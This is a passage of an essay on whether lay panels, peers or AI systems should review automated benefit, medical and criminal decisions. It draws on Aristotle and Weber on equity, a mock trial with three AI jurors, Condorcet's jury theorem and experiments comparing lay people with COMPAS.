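*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) is in effect a reply to Ebrahimi Afrouzi. The same journal published both papers on the same day. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. If they are right, role-reversibility serves at least one end that AI judges could not achieve.

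Mercy is hard to automate because it is leniency that nobody has a right to. If the agency programmed its software to write off any debt below €400 when the claimant was looking after a sick relative, Ruth would have a right to the write-off, so it would not be mercy. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, a notice of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it. The notice's conclusion, that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice, is more modest than that of the 2023 article.

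The modest version is easier to defend. Software no longer has to follow a fixed list of conditions, and a language model that reads Ruth's whole letter can recommend leniency for a reason that no programmer thought of. This may not count as mercy if mercy requires someone to give up a thing they were entitled to insist on, because software is not entitled to anything. Software then cannot show mercy by definition, but Ruth still keeps her €310.

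The same definition is awkward for human reviewers. Unlike a landlord who forgives Ruth a month's rent, five claimants who waive her debt to the agency give up other people's money. Ransome (2008), in *Above the Sceptred Sway*, argues that several attempts to reconcile mercy with justice have failed, and that the case for mercy as a virtue has to start outside the law. Gray (2024) describes the objection of sceptics such as Dan Markel that mercy for convicted offenders treats other offenders unequally and denies voters the legitimate results of the democratic process. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, takes the opposite view and gives mercy a strong role in adjudication.

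The sceptics' democratic objection is much weaker if the legislature has given someone the power to waive debts, because using that power carries out what the voters' representatives decided. A peer panel could hold such a power. A panel that waived debts without it would be giving away public money on its own authority.

### Aristotle and Weber on the single case

Much of what looks like mercy towards Ruth may be equity, which is a form of justice. In *Nicomachean Ethics* V.10, Aristotle says that legislators have to write in general terms, and that some cases will not fit what they wrote. He blames neither the law nor the legislator, since human affairs are too varied for a general statement to be right every time. In such cases, equity fills the gap with what the legislator would have said if present. He compares this to the leaden rule that builders used for a moulding in the style of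 Lesbos, because the lead bent to the shape of the stone.

In the *Rhetoric*, part of *The Complete Aristotle*, Aristotle adds that legislators leave some of these gaps in the law knowingly. A law against wounding with a weapon cannot list every weapon by kind and size, because a lifetime would be too short to finish the list. The law therefore has to use broad words, which also cover a man who strikes someone while wearing a metal ring. Under equity, he is innocent of that offence.

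This test is stricter than sympathy. In Ruth's case, a reviewer would ask whether the legislators would have counted her brother's grocery money if they had thought of a patient sent home at a day's notice. They might well have exempted it, but they had evidently thought about visitors, because they set a limit of four weeks, and he stayed for seven. A reviewer cannot call every harsh result an oversight. The test also does not require a peer, since a judge can apply it. Other claimants may know better than a judge how long a patient needs help after an operation, but they are less likely to know what the legislature was trying to achieve.

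The German sociologist Max Weber had more doubts about deciding case by case. Kennedy explains in *The Disenchantment of Logically Formal Legal Rationality* that, for Weber, modern legal authority depends on officials applying general norms impersonally, so that people obey the norms rather than the official. In the most formal version, jurists treat the law as a system without gaps, and anything they cannot express in legal terms as legally irrelevant. Ruth's caseworker treated facts that had no field in the database in much the same way. Weber also mentions the idea of the judge as an automaton that takes in files and fees at the top and drops out a verdict with reasons at the bottom. He thought jurists angrily rejected this picture perhaps because a consistently bureaucratic legal system would come close to it.

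Weber contrasted formal law with informal judgment by concrete ethical or practical considerations, which he called Kadi justice after the judges of Islamic courts. The label is unfair to actual kadis, who applied an elaborate body of law. Weber thought that much of English justice was of this kind, and that German juries, which gave no reasons for their verdicts, often worked this way too.

Weber worried that nobody could predict the result of discretionary judgment. For a generation after France occupied Tunisia, a religious court continued to decide land disputes at its own discretion, which Weber regarded as a tangible handicap for capitalism. An investor who cannot tell who will own a field next year has little reason to plant olives in it. Weber also distrusted the public's sense of justice, which he believed party leaders and the press normally staged or directed.

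Yet Weber saw that predictability does not benefit everyone equally. People without property, he wrote, "are not served by a formal 'equality before the law'" or by the calculable courts that business wanted. They expect justice to make up for their poorer chances in life, and he thought it could do so only if it was largely informal. A company that lets flats can plan around a four-week rule, but Ruth could not, because she had one day to find her brother a bed.

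Weber described this conflict but did not recommend informal justice as the solution. He noted that England's courts, although less formal than those on the Continent, had in effect long denied justice to the economically weak. A panel of residents who had spent a month reading about benefit fraud might treat Ruth more harshly than the rule does.

Weber's categories also include one that a panel could aim for, which he called substantive rationality. Kennedy explains that this kind of decision-maker does rely on norms, but ethical or political ones from outside the law. A panel would be deciding in this way if it wrote that it does not count money spent on the care of a sick relative, and then treated the next claimant accordingly. Claimants could then predict its decisions to some extent, and the legislature could overrule the panel if it disagreed.

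### Objections to lay review

Opponents can illustrate the worry about unpredictability with a case like Ruth's. If half of all the panels an agency might convene would waive her debt, two claimants with identical facts, each before a different panel, would have a 50 per cent chance of getting different results. Software would treat them the same, and it could also give them the result in advance. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a country in which a language model called Judge.AI decides cases and gives advisory opinions beforehand. Ruth could have asked such a system in May whether her brother's money would count, but a panel that meets after the event can't give her that advance answer.

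Pointing to inconsistent officials, such as the bail magistrates in Harris County, does not answer the objection that panels are inconsistent, because the alternative here is software. A better answer is that software can compare people only by the data it uses. Another claimant with the same register entry and deposits may be hiding a partner with a good salary, and a hearing could reveal the difference between the two women. If their circumstances match, however, the objection stands. The agency can reduce the problem by publishing panel decisions and asking later panels to follow them or explain why not, but the more closely panels follow earlier decisions, the less they can adapt to individual cases.

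Lay reviewers may also be prejudiced. Residents may dislike immigrants or single mothers, and claimants may side with one another. Choosing members by lot limits the influence of one bigoted person, but a representative panel will share any prejudice that most of the town holds. Officials have prejudices too, as the bail overrides in Kentucky suggest. But an agency can compare one official's decisions over several years, whereas a panel that sits for a day breaks up before anyone could notice a pattern.

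One safeguard is to let panels change a decision only in the affected person's favour. Similarly, in England and the United States, a jury's acquittal is normally final, but a higher court can overturn a conviction. Prejudice could still influence whom the panel helps, but no one would end up worse off than under the software's decision.

Weber noticed that juries don't give reasons for their verdicts. People who object to software because it doesn't justify its decisions should also object to a panel of five claimants that refuses a claim without explanation. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* points out that an unexplained decision looks arbitrary even when it is correct, and this applies to a jury as much as to a model. But a panel can write down which facts it accepted and why they mattered, and the agency needs this information anyway to correct its register. Giving reasons does make mercy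 harder, because the next claimant can demand that the panel apply to her any reason it gave for sparing Ruth.

Lay panel members' lack of expertise rules them out for some questions but hardly matters for others. It takes an analyst who can run the model to determine whether Ruth's score would have stayed below 0.70 without the false entry, and a lawyer to determine whether a brother's contribution is income under the statute. But nobody needs a qualification to decide whether Ruth is telling the truth about what the €900 paid for. A panel could leave the technical questions to experts and decide the rest, although its members might then defer to the expert as a caseworker can defer to a score.

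Finally, when five people vote, each can feel that the other four decided. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) defends human judges partly because they are moral agents whom others can hold accountable for misapplying a principle. This argument is much stronger for a named judge than for a juror, who is harder to hold accountable after returning to an ordinary job.

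Pasquale's review in Jotwell mentions a warning by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant that companies might use robots as "liability shields". An agency could use a panel of claimants in the same way, by telling Ruth that her own peers had turned her down. The law can prevent this by keeping the agency responsible for whatever its panel decides and giving claimants a right to go to court. But the law cannot make each member feel as responsible as a judge sitting alone would, which seems to be an unavoidable drawback of deciding in groups.

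### Fellow claimants or random residents

The arguments for judgment by peers differ from those for a random jury, though they often sound alike. The case for peers is mostly about knowledge. People who have lived on housing benefit know how often relatives help each other with cash, and they may notice things about Ruth that an official would miss. In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral…*, van Grunsven uses the term moral perception for how we recognise others, often without effort, as people who act, express themselves and deserve a response. Some people get less of this recognition than others. For example, non-autistic people often have trouble reading autistic people.

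The argument for a random jury's authority is that public rules belong to the whole community, so a fair sample of its members should have a say in how the rules apply. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) similarly argues, on theoretical grounds, that democratic legitimacy comes from a continuing exchange between the law and the community, in which people use their own judgment and so help to define what kind of community they are. The paper uses this account to explain why AI lacks legitimacy. The same account is also a reason not to leave such judgments entirely to benefit claimants, who are only one part of the community.

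If five claimants heard Ruth's appeal, they would probably ask about the deposits straight away, and they could judge whether an ordinary claimant would have known about the four-week rule. They would be less suited to decide whether to waive the €310, because each waiver makes it more likely that a panel will one day waive a debt of their own. Randomly chosen residents have no such interest, though as taxpayers they have a slight interest in refusing waivers. But many of them have never claimed a benefit and don't expect to, so being in Ruth's position is only a theoretical possibility for them. A panel of nine that included two or three claimants would have much of the claimants' knowledge without giving them control.

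A medical case leads to a different conclusion. Daniel, also invented, has kidney failure. His hospital's software estimates how likely each patient is to keep taking the drugs that prevent the body from rejecting a transplant, and patients below 70 per cent don't go on the waiting list. Daniel scores 58 per cent, mostly because he missed five of his last twelve appointments, though he has never missed a dose of his medicine. He is autistic, and the clinic had moved its waiting area into a noisy entrance hall.

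An autistic reviewer might ask about the waiting area at once, while a busy consultant might see only an unreliable patient. But no panel of patients can estimate how long a kidney would last in Daniel's body, so doctors have to make that estimate. The hospital's choice of peers also matters a great deal. Other patients on dialysis know his daily life best, but they are waiting for the same kidneys, and some of them will wait longer if he joins the list. Someone who already has a working transplant knows what the treatment requires and is not competing with him for now.

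Randomly chosen residents could more easily end up in Daniel's position than in Ruth's, because rich people's kidneys fail too. But they know little that would help them judge whether he will take his drugs. They are better placed to consider whether the hospital should rank patients by reliability at all, and how to weigh the expected life of a kidney against a patient's need for it. The answers would apply to every patient, so it makes more sense to ask a citizens' jury once than to ask a new panel in every appeal. In medicine, then, the argument from community judgment supports having lay people set rules more than having them decide cases.

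### Three AI jurors

The University of North Carolina School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes a mock trial the school held on 24 October 2025 with three AI systems as the jury. The fictional defendant, Henry Justus, was a Black 17-year-old who stood behind a white 15-year-old boy while another student demanded the boy's money. The prosecution argued that Justus's size, position and stare made him an accomplice. Justus testified that he knew nothing about the robbery.

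Law students played the lawyers and witnesses without a script, and the organisers gave live transcripts to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The three then deliberated over several rounds. At first, ChatGPT leaned towards conviction, Claude leaned towards acquittal, and Grok was undecided. All three eventually reached a verdict of not guilty because the defendant's presence did not prove that he shared the robber's intent.

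Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the trial, based it on a juvenile case in which he defended the accused. The real judge convicted quickly, and the state's Court of Appeals upheld the decision. We can infer little about accuracy from this, because we don't know for certain what the real boy intended, the students' testimony was new, and no jury had heard the original case. The AI jurors also seemed unsure of the standard of proof, since some gave confidence scores of about 0.55 and called themselves undecided. Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher who took part in a discussion afterwards, pointed out that anyone only 55 per cent sure of guilt should acquit.

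Even if newer models make no such mistakes and reach more accurate verdicts than human jurors, something might still be missing. Eisha Jain, another law professor in the discussion, mentioned life experience. Human jurors would have thought about how they themselves judged situations at 15. But if the AI verdicts are accurate without that experience, it is not needed to get the facts right.

Reasons are a less obvious candidate, because the AI jurors gave some and human juries usually give none. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) argues that an AI's reasons would be of the wrong kind. The paper imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts a human judge's rulings word for word from patterns in earlier texts. The monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, it can reply only that these words tend to appear after those words, which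 does not attempt to justify the order. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that every AI system that works by correlation has this defect, however accurate it is.

The mock jurors' answers, however, did not resemble the monster's. ChatGPT concluded that the prosecution had to prove shared intent and that the record was ambiguous. That is the right kind of answer, and a prosecutor could dispute it. We can also describe a human judge's brain in purely physical terms without concluding that the judge has no reasons. It is fair to ask whether a model's stated reasons produced its verdict, but people ask the same about judges.

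UNC School of Law also reports that Jain doubted the AI jurors would treat jury nullification as an option. In jury nullification, jurors acquit someone despite sufficient evidence because they think the case should not be in a criminal court. A court could instruct AI jurors to consider it, but the state would probably write those instructions and so decide how often juries may defy it. The same few models would also be used in every trial, so a single update could shift verdicts throughout the country, whereas a government that wanted to influence human jurors would have to influence each new jury separately. AI jurors would lack this independence however accurate they became, and that is a stronger argument for a random jury than anything about how jurors think.

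Chakravarti argues in *AI is showing up in court cases* that only a human jury can grapple with the moral weight of finding someone guilty. Paar (2026) argues that AI is structurally incompatible with judging, so improving it would not help unless a society rethought the role of its courts and of law itself. Joseph Kennedy agrees that AI should not serve on criminal juries, because people want and need other humans to judge them when their liberty is at stake. But he wonders whether people who had relied on AI for medical and financial advice for ten years might come to see it as an equally legitimate judge. That would remove the public's preference for human jurors but not the need for a check on the state.

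Kennedy also pointed out that most American defendants never get a jury trial because they accept a plea bargain, so their realistic alternative to an AI trial is no trial. Ruth is in a similar position. An accurate AI reviewer that asked for her side of the story in July would prevent more hardship than five sympathetic claimants who could not meet until October.

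## The mathematics of adding reviewers

If five claimants hear Ruth's appeal, they will have to decide whether her claim was too high. It matters whether five people would get this right more often than one. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out an answer in a 1785 theorem, and many arguments for democracy still build on it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet assumed that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that the majority decides. Each member of the panel finds the correct answer with the same probability *p*, and one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. For a panel with an odd number of members *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

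*P*(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*. Here *k* is the number of members who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*.

If each member of a panel of three is independently right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, compared with 0.60 for one person. With five members, it is right with probability 0.683. As long as each member is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy keeps rising with the size of the panel and approaches certainty.

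Adding members makes a panel less accurate if each member is right less than half the time. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, a panel of five deciding by majority vote is right only 31.7 per cent of the time. This could happen on a panel of claimants if most claimants wrongly believed that money from a relative never counts as income.

Members do not all have to be equally accurate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the majority in a very large group is still almost certain to be right if members are right more than half the time on average. In a small panel, though, weak members can outvote a strong one. If a caseworker who is right 80 per cent of the time sits with two people who are right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time.

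### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Independence is the assumption real panels are most likely to violate. A secret ballot does not guarantee independence, because reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake after reading the same file. If five reviewers look at Ruth's entry in the population register, all five will see a second adult at her address.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, built this into the theorem. In their model *p* is the probability that a member interprets the evidence as an ideal reader would. But sometimes the evidence is misleading, and then even the ideal reader gets the case wrong. If the evidence points the right way with probability *m*, the majority is right with probability

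*m* · *P*(*n*) + (1 − *m*) · (1 − *P*(*n*))

The second term covers cases where the file is misleading and the majority misreads it. As the panel grows, *P*(*n*) approaches 1 and the expression approaches *m*. So if one case in five misleads the whole panel, accuracy cannot exceed 80 per cent, however large the panel.

| Panel size | Independent members, each right 60% of the time | Independent members, each right 40% of the time | Members read the file correctly 60% of the time, but one file in five is misleading |
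|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 56.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 58.9% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 61.0% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 21.3% | 67.2% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% | 78.7% |

Shared error also makes agreement less reassuring. A unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. If five independent members are each right 60 per cent of the time, a unanimous verdict is right 88 per cent of the time. If one file in five is misleading, the figure falls to 73 per cent.

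The same five independent members would split three to two in 58 per cent of cases, so a narrow vote is not a sign that a panel has failed. Sasahara and colleagues suggest treating too few splits as a warning. If an agency's panels split less often than independent members would, and easy cases or differences in ability cannot explain it, the members are probably making the same errors.

The machine's score can be a source of shared error. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) analyses a model in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise decides alone. Suppose the leader is a score that is right 80 per cent of the time, and that each panel member copies it in one case in five and is right 60 per cent of the time when deciding alone.

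Each member is now right 68 per cent of the time when the score is right and 48 per cent of the time when it is wrong. A panel of five is right in 74 per cent of all cases, up from 68 per cent without the score. But when the score is wrong, the panel's accuracy drops from 68 to 46 per cent. So the score makes the panel more accurate overall but worse at catching the score's mistakes, and catching those mistakes is the main reason for having a review.

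A larger panel would catch even fewer of them, because each member is now right less than half the time in those cases. In Karge's model, members like these reach the tipping point when they copy the leader in one case in six. If the leader is no more accurate than the members, that much copying produces a correlation of only about 0.03 between two members' votes, so an agency could easily overlook it.

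Reviewers, too, may treat an AI recommendation as independent of what they already know when both rest on the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. Ruth's caseworker may have made this mistake when checking the flag against the register it came from.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026), by Berger, Analytis and colleagues, reanalysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to rearrest. Its estimates imply that seeing the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about five when it was wrong. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time, so people gained on average.

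### What a peer can add

Someone with separate information can improve a decision despite being less accurate alone. Suppose the software is right 80 per cent of the time, and two claimants, who haven't seen its score, are each right 70 per cent of the time. The first claimant judges the case. If she agrees with the software, the decision stands, and if she disagrees, the second claimant decides. With independent errors, this gets the right result in three ways:

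- the software and the first claimant are both right (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56);
- the software is right, the first claimant is wrong and the second is right (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168);
- the software is wrong and both claimants are right (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.098).

The total is 82.6 per cent, which is better than the software alone. Two more programs that made exactly the same mistakes as the first would have left accuracy at 80 per cent. But the claimants' errors also have to be independent of each other. If they always agree because they have the same misconceptions, they decide every case and accuracy falls to 70 per cent.

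*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested this procedure on six real datasets, including skin cancer, deepfake videos and rearrest. In all six, the procedure was more accurate than a majority vote of three people but less accurate than the machine alone. One reason is that people's errors overlapped with the machine's, since some cases are hard for everyone. In the same team's ten-dataset study, when the machine was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person sided against the machine only 47 per cent of the time.

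*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) found that a person and a machine together can outperform either one alone even if one is less accurate, provided the gap in accuracy is not too large. How large the gap can be depends on how closely their judgments are correlated.

These procedures only count votes, but a peer on a panel can also ask questions. If one claimant asks Ruth who is living in her flat, all five learn that the register is out of date. In Dietrich and List's model, this improves the evidence. Suppose such questions halve the share of misleading files, from one in five to one in ten. The accuracy of a panel of five then rises from 61.0 to 64.6 per cent, compared with 64.0 per cent for a panel of nine that asks nothing. The maximum accuracy for very large panels also rises, from 80 to 90 per cent.

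Discussion makes the members' votes less independent because they share more information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that discussion still usually improves judgment, but that members can also pass on misleading evidence or follow a bad leader. Only experiments with real groups can show how often discussion helps and how often it misleads.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

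Condorcet compared large panels with small ones, but an agency needs to compare review with leaving its decisions alone. Let *w* be the share of decisions that are wrong. Let *c* be the correction rate, the share of wrong decisions that reviewers reverse, and let *f* be the false-overturn rate, the share of right decisions that they reverse. Accuracy before review is 1 − *w*. After review it is

*w* · *c* + (1 − *w*) · (1 − *f*)

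Subtracting the first from the second shows that accuracy changes by *w* · *c* − (1 − *w*) · *f*. Review therefore improves accuracy only if

*w* · *c* > (1 − *w*) · *f*

In words, the share of wrong decisions times the correction rate must exceed the share of right decisions times the false-overturn rate.

Review lowered the accuracy of the agency that stopped 1,000 payments, 100 of them wrongly, when reviewers corrected 60 per cent of the wrong decisions. If they corrected 70 per cent but still overturned 10 per cent of the right ones, they would remove 70 errors and add 90, and accuracy would fall from 90 to 88 per cent. These reviewers would be seven times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one, but they would still lower accuracy because there are nine times as many right decisions as wrong ones.

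The review is still worth having if wrongly stopping a payment is more than 9/7 (about 1.3) times as harmful as wrongly continuing one. An agency that considers families like Ruth's may well set the ratio higher.

The agency could also use a panel of three such reviewers. If they judge separately and their errors are independent, a majority corrects 78.4 per cent of the wrong decisions and overturns only 2.8 per cent of the right ones. That removes about 78 errors and adds about 25. If all three make the same mistakes, the panel removes 70 errors and adds 90, just as a single reviewer would, at three times the cost.

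If a panel is equally accurate on right and wrong decisions, the condition is simply that the panel must be right more often than the decisions it reviews. Five independent members who are each right 60 per cent of the time fall far short of software that is right 90 per cent of the time. It would take about 40 such members to match it.

### Choosing which cases to review

Now suppose that 200 of the 1,000 claimants appeal, and that 80 of those 200 decisions are wrong. The same single reviewers, who correct 70 per cent of wrong decisions and overturn 10 per cent of right ones, remove 56 errors and add 12. The number of errors across all 1,000 decisions falls from 100 to 56, but these include the 20 wrong decisions that claimants never appealed.

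The reviewers are no better than before, but 40 per cent of the decisions they review are wrong instead of 10 per cent. With these rates, review improves accuracy whenever more than one decision in eight is wrong. An agency should therefore send reviewers the cases where errors are concentrated, such as flags that rely on old register entries. This assumes the reviewers' rates stay the same, which may be optimistic if the selected cases are also the hardest to judge.

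Errors are more common among appealed decisions only if people with good grounds are more likely to appeal. Huq feared that money and education have more influence on who appeals. If the 200 appellants were no more likely than anyone else to have been wrongly treated, only 20 of the decisions they appealed would be wrong, and review would remove 14 errors and add 18.

Laqueur and Copus (2020), in *Machines Finding Injustice*, propose using a statistical model to find promising cases in courts and agencies where people make the decisions. The model learns from a court's past decisions to predict how it would normally decide a case. It leaves out things that should not matter, such as which judge heard the case, the time of day, or whether the judge's football team won the night before. The prediction then estimates how many of the court's judges would grant the request.

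Laqueur and Copus define the estimated degree of error as the gap between the model's prediction and the judge's decision. If the model gives an asylum claim a 0.95 chance of success and the judge grants it, the gap is 0.05, and there is little reason to review the decision. If the judge refuses it, the gap is 0.95, and the case goes to the top of the list for review. Cases that judges would grant about half the time are less useful for correcting errors, though they may show where the law needs clarifying.

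Human reviewers would still decide every case the model selected. Laqueur and Copus observe that if the model selected only errors, reviewers could reduce the number of errors by tossing a coin. In the formula, *w* would be 1, so reviewers would have no right decisions to overturn.

The method could work for Ruth if caseworkers usually lift flags like hers after a telephone call, because her caseworker's decision to confirm the flag would stand out. It would not work on software that applies one rule to everyone, because every decision would match the software's past decisions. Robodebt's averaging was wrong in the same way every time, so a model trained on those debts would have found nothing unusual.

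An unusual decision may also be correct. In Harris County, many of the bail decisions that simple rules failed to predict had good explanations, such as facts that a magistrate learned at the hearing. Conversely, the model can fail to flag a wrong refusal when the applicant's best argument is missing from the file, because the refusal would look normal. Laqueur and Copus would therefore keep other routes to review, and they suggest charging higher fees for appeals that the model rates as weak. Confident litigants could then challenge the model, but only if they could pay, and Ruth could not easily have paid in August.

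Laqueur and Copus define an error as a decision that most of the court's judges would reject. This definition is convenient when nothing else can settle who was right, but it prevents the method from finding mistakes that most judges make. In *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2024) later predicted rearrests instead of decisions, and estimated that New York's parole board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate. If so, many of the board's ordinary refusals were unnecessary, and a search for unusual decisions would have missed them.

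### Cases without an agreed right answer

All these calculations require a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. There is a correct answer to whether Ruth's brother stayed for more than four weeks, but there may not be one to whether the agency should forgive her the €310, in which case nobody can say what would count as a false overturn. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a standard that a society has already settled on would be enough for the theorem. But an agency cannot define the correct answer as whatever the panel decides, because a panel of any size would then be right by definition.

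Condorcet's formula can still measure how consistent panels would be. Suppose 60 per cent of residents would waive Ruth's debt, and the agency draws panels by lot. One randomly chosen resident would waive it 60 per cent of the time, a panel of five 68 per cent of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98 per cent of the time, assuming members vote as they would alone. Two separate panels of five would reach the same result 57 per cent of the time, and two panels of 101 about 96 per cent of the time. Larger panels would make Ruth's result depend less on which residents were drawn, even if the 40 per cent who would refuse her are right.

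## Controlled experiments on accuracy

Researchers can measure reviewers' accuracy, correction rates and false overturns by giving them cases with known outcomes. Most have used the cases of criminal defendants, because court records show who was later rearrested, and most have recruited lay people online. The main exception is a field experiment in Colorado, where teams of social workers decided real cases about children.

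### Lay people against COMPAS

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They used the records of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and recruited 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, which gave their sex, age, current charge and number of earlier offences, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. Participants learned after each answer whether it was right.

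The average participant was right 62 per cent of the time, and COMPAS 65 per cent. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the pooled judgement of the twenty people who assessed each defendant was right 67 per cent of the time. COMPAS uses more than a hundred pieces of information, but Dressel and Farid matched its accuracy with a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions. The comparison therefore reflects COMPAS's weakness at least as much as the participants' skill.

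Pooling helped much less than Condorcet's theorem predicts. If 20 people are each right 62 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority should be right about 86 per cent of the time. The participants evidently misjudged many of the same defendants.

The crowd also shared mistakes with COMPAS. They agreed on 692 of the 1,000 defendants, which, with the two accuracy figures, implies that both were right about roughly 507 people and both wrong about 185. The crowd alone was right about 163, and COMPAS alone about 145. If the crowd had reviewed COMPAS with the power to overrule it, it would have corrected 47 per cent of the software's mistakes and reversed 22 per cent of its correct predictions, for a net gain of 18 correct predictions in 1,000.

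The study drew several replies. *Can Nonexperts Really Emulate Statistical Learning Methods?* reanalysed the data and concluded that statistical methods outperform the lay crowd in important ways the original comparison overlooked. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, several of whom worked for the Administrative Office of the US Courts, wrote a rejoinder to what they saw as an attack on statistical prediction in general.

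Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the feedback had helped the participants. Judges seldom find out soon, if ever, whether their predictions were right. The researchers ran four new experiments with 645 people and chose at random who would receive feedback. Two used the Broward County defendants, first with any rearrest as the outcome and then with rearrest for a violent crime, which is much rarer.

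| | Any rearrest | Rearrest for a violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with this outcome | 48% | 11% |
| Accuracy of participants with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| Accuracy of participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Accuracy of COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Accuracy of predicting that nobody will be rearrested | 52% | 89% |

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls the lay participants' good performance in the 2018 study "likely an artefact of study design" because they received feedback. The table supports this only in part. On the original task, participants without feedback did only two points worse. Feedback mattered far more for violent crime, where people without it predicted far too many arrests even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare the outcome was. The good performance in 2018 therefore seems to owe more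 to Dressel and Farid's choice of an outcome that applied to nearly half the defendants than to the feedback. Scientific American reported that researchers from the 2018 study contested the new results.

More information did not help the participants either. In the other two experiments, which used records from two other states, Lin and colleagues gave some participants ten further facts about each offender, such as employment and drinking problems. In one of these experiments, the half of the offenders these participants thought riskiest included 58 per cent of those who later returned to prison. The figure would have been 50 per cent for a half picked at random. It was 74 per cent for an established risk checklist and 80 per cent for the researchers' own statistical model.

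A benefits panel could easily make the same mistake about rare outcomes. If one flag in ten is false, and nobody tells the panel's members afterwards which ones, they may keep assuming that half are false. The agency could reduce this risk by sending them the results of later investigations.

### Groups that see the machine's prediction

Dressel and Farid's participants never saw what COMPAS had predicted, whereas a reviewer normally knows the decision under review. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, showed people both the defendant's record and the COMPAS prediction. They recruited 326 people from the same website and randomly assigned them to work alone or in groups of three. Some people dropped out, leaving 93 individuals and 92 groups in the final comparison, and 43 of those groups were pairs. Each group discussed its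 cases in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer. Everyone practised on eight cases with feedback and then decided six without it.

Researchers in this field call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. The under-reliance rate is therefore the false-overturn rate, and the correction rate is 100 per cent minus the over-reliance rate.

| | Individuals | Groups |
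|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Wrong predictions that they accepted (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Right predictions that they rejected (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45), and both figures are close to the 56.7 per cent that COMPAS achieved on the pool of cases. The differences in reliance are too large to attribute to chance. Groups wrongly overturned fewer of the software's correct predictions than individuals did, but they corrected only 32 per cent of its mistakes, compared with 47 per cent for individuals.

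Suppose these reviewers had checked the agency's 1,000 stopped payments, of which 100 were wrong. At the same rates, individuals would correct 47 mistakes and make 333 new ones, so accuracy would fall from 90 to 61 per cent. Groups would correct 32 and make 216, so accuracy would fall to 72 per cent. Real reviewers would probably trust such accurate software more than these rates imply. Still, groups can be more accurate overall yet protect fewer of the people whose payments the agency has wrongly stopped.

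In the chat logs, many discussions began with COMPAS's prediction, and some groups used it to settle disagreements, which may partly explain why groups followed it. One participant wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". Requiring unanimity probably encouraged this. A panel of five that votes does not need a tiebreaker, and an agency could also withhold the prediction until each member has written down a first opinion. Choosing members who think differently may help less than hoped, since groups whose members had judged earlier cases differently relied less on COMPAS but were no more accurate.

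Groups treated Black and white defendants more evenly than individuals did on one of the three main measures of fairness. Individuals judged 48 per cent of Black defendants correctly, 14 percentage points less than for white defendants, while the gap for groups was 2 points. Chiang and colleagues found no reliable difference between groups and individuals on the other two measures. For example, groups were about as consistent as individuals when two profiles differed only in race.

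The experiment also bears on the worry that panel members feel less responsible because others share the decision. Afterwards, participants divided the blame for each mistake among everyone involved, including the software. Relative to an equal share, group members blamed themselves about as much as individuals did. But an equal share is smaller in a group, so each member took less of the blame than someone who had decided alone.

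### Second opinions and dissent

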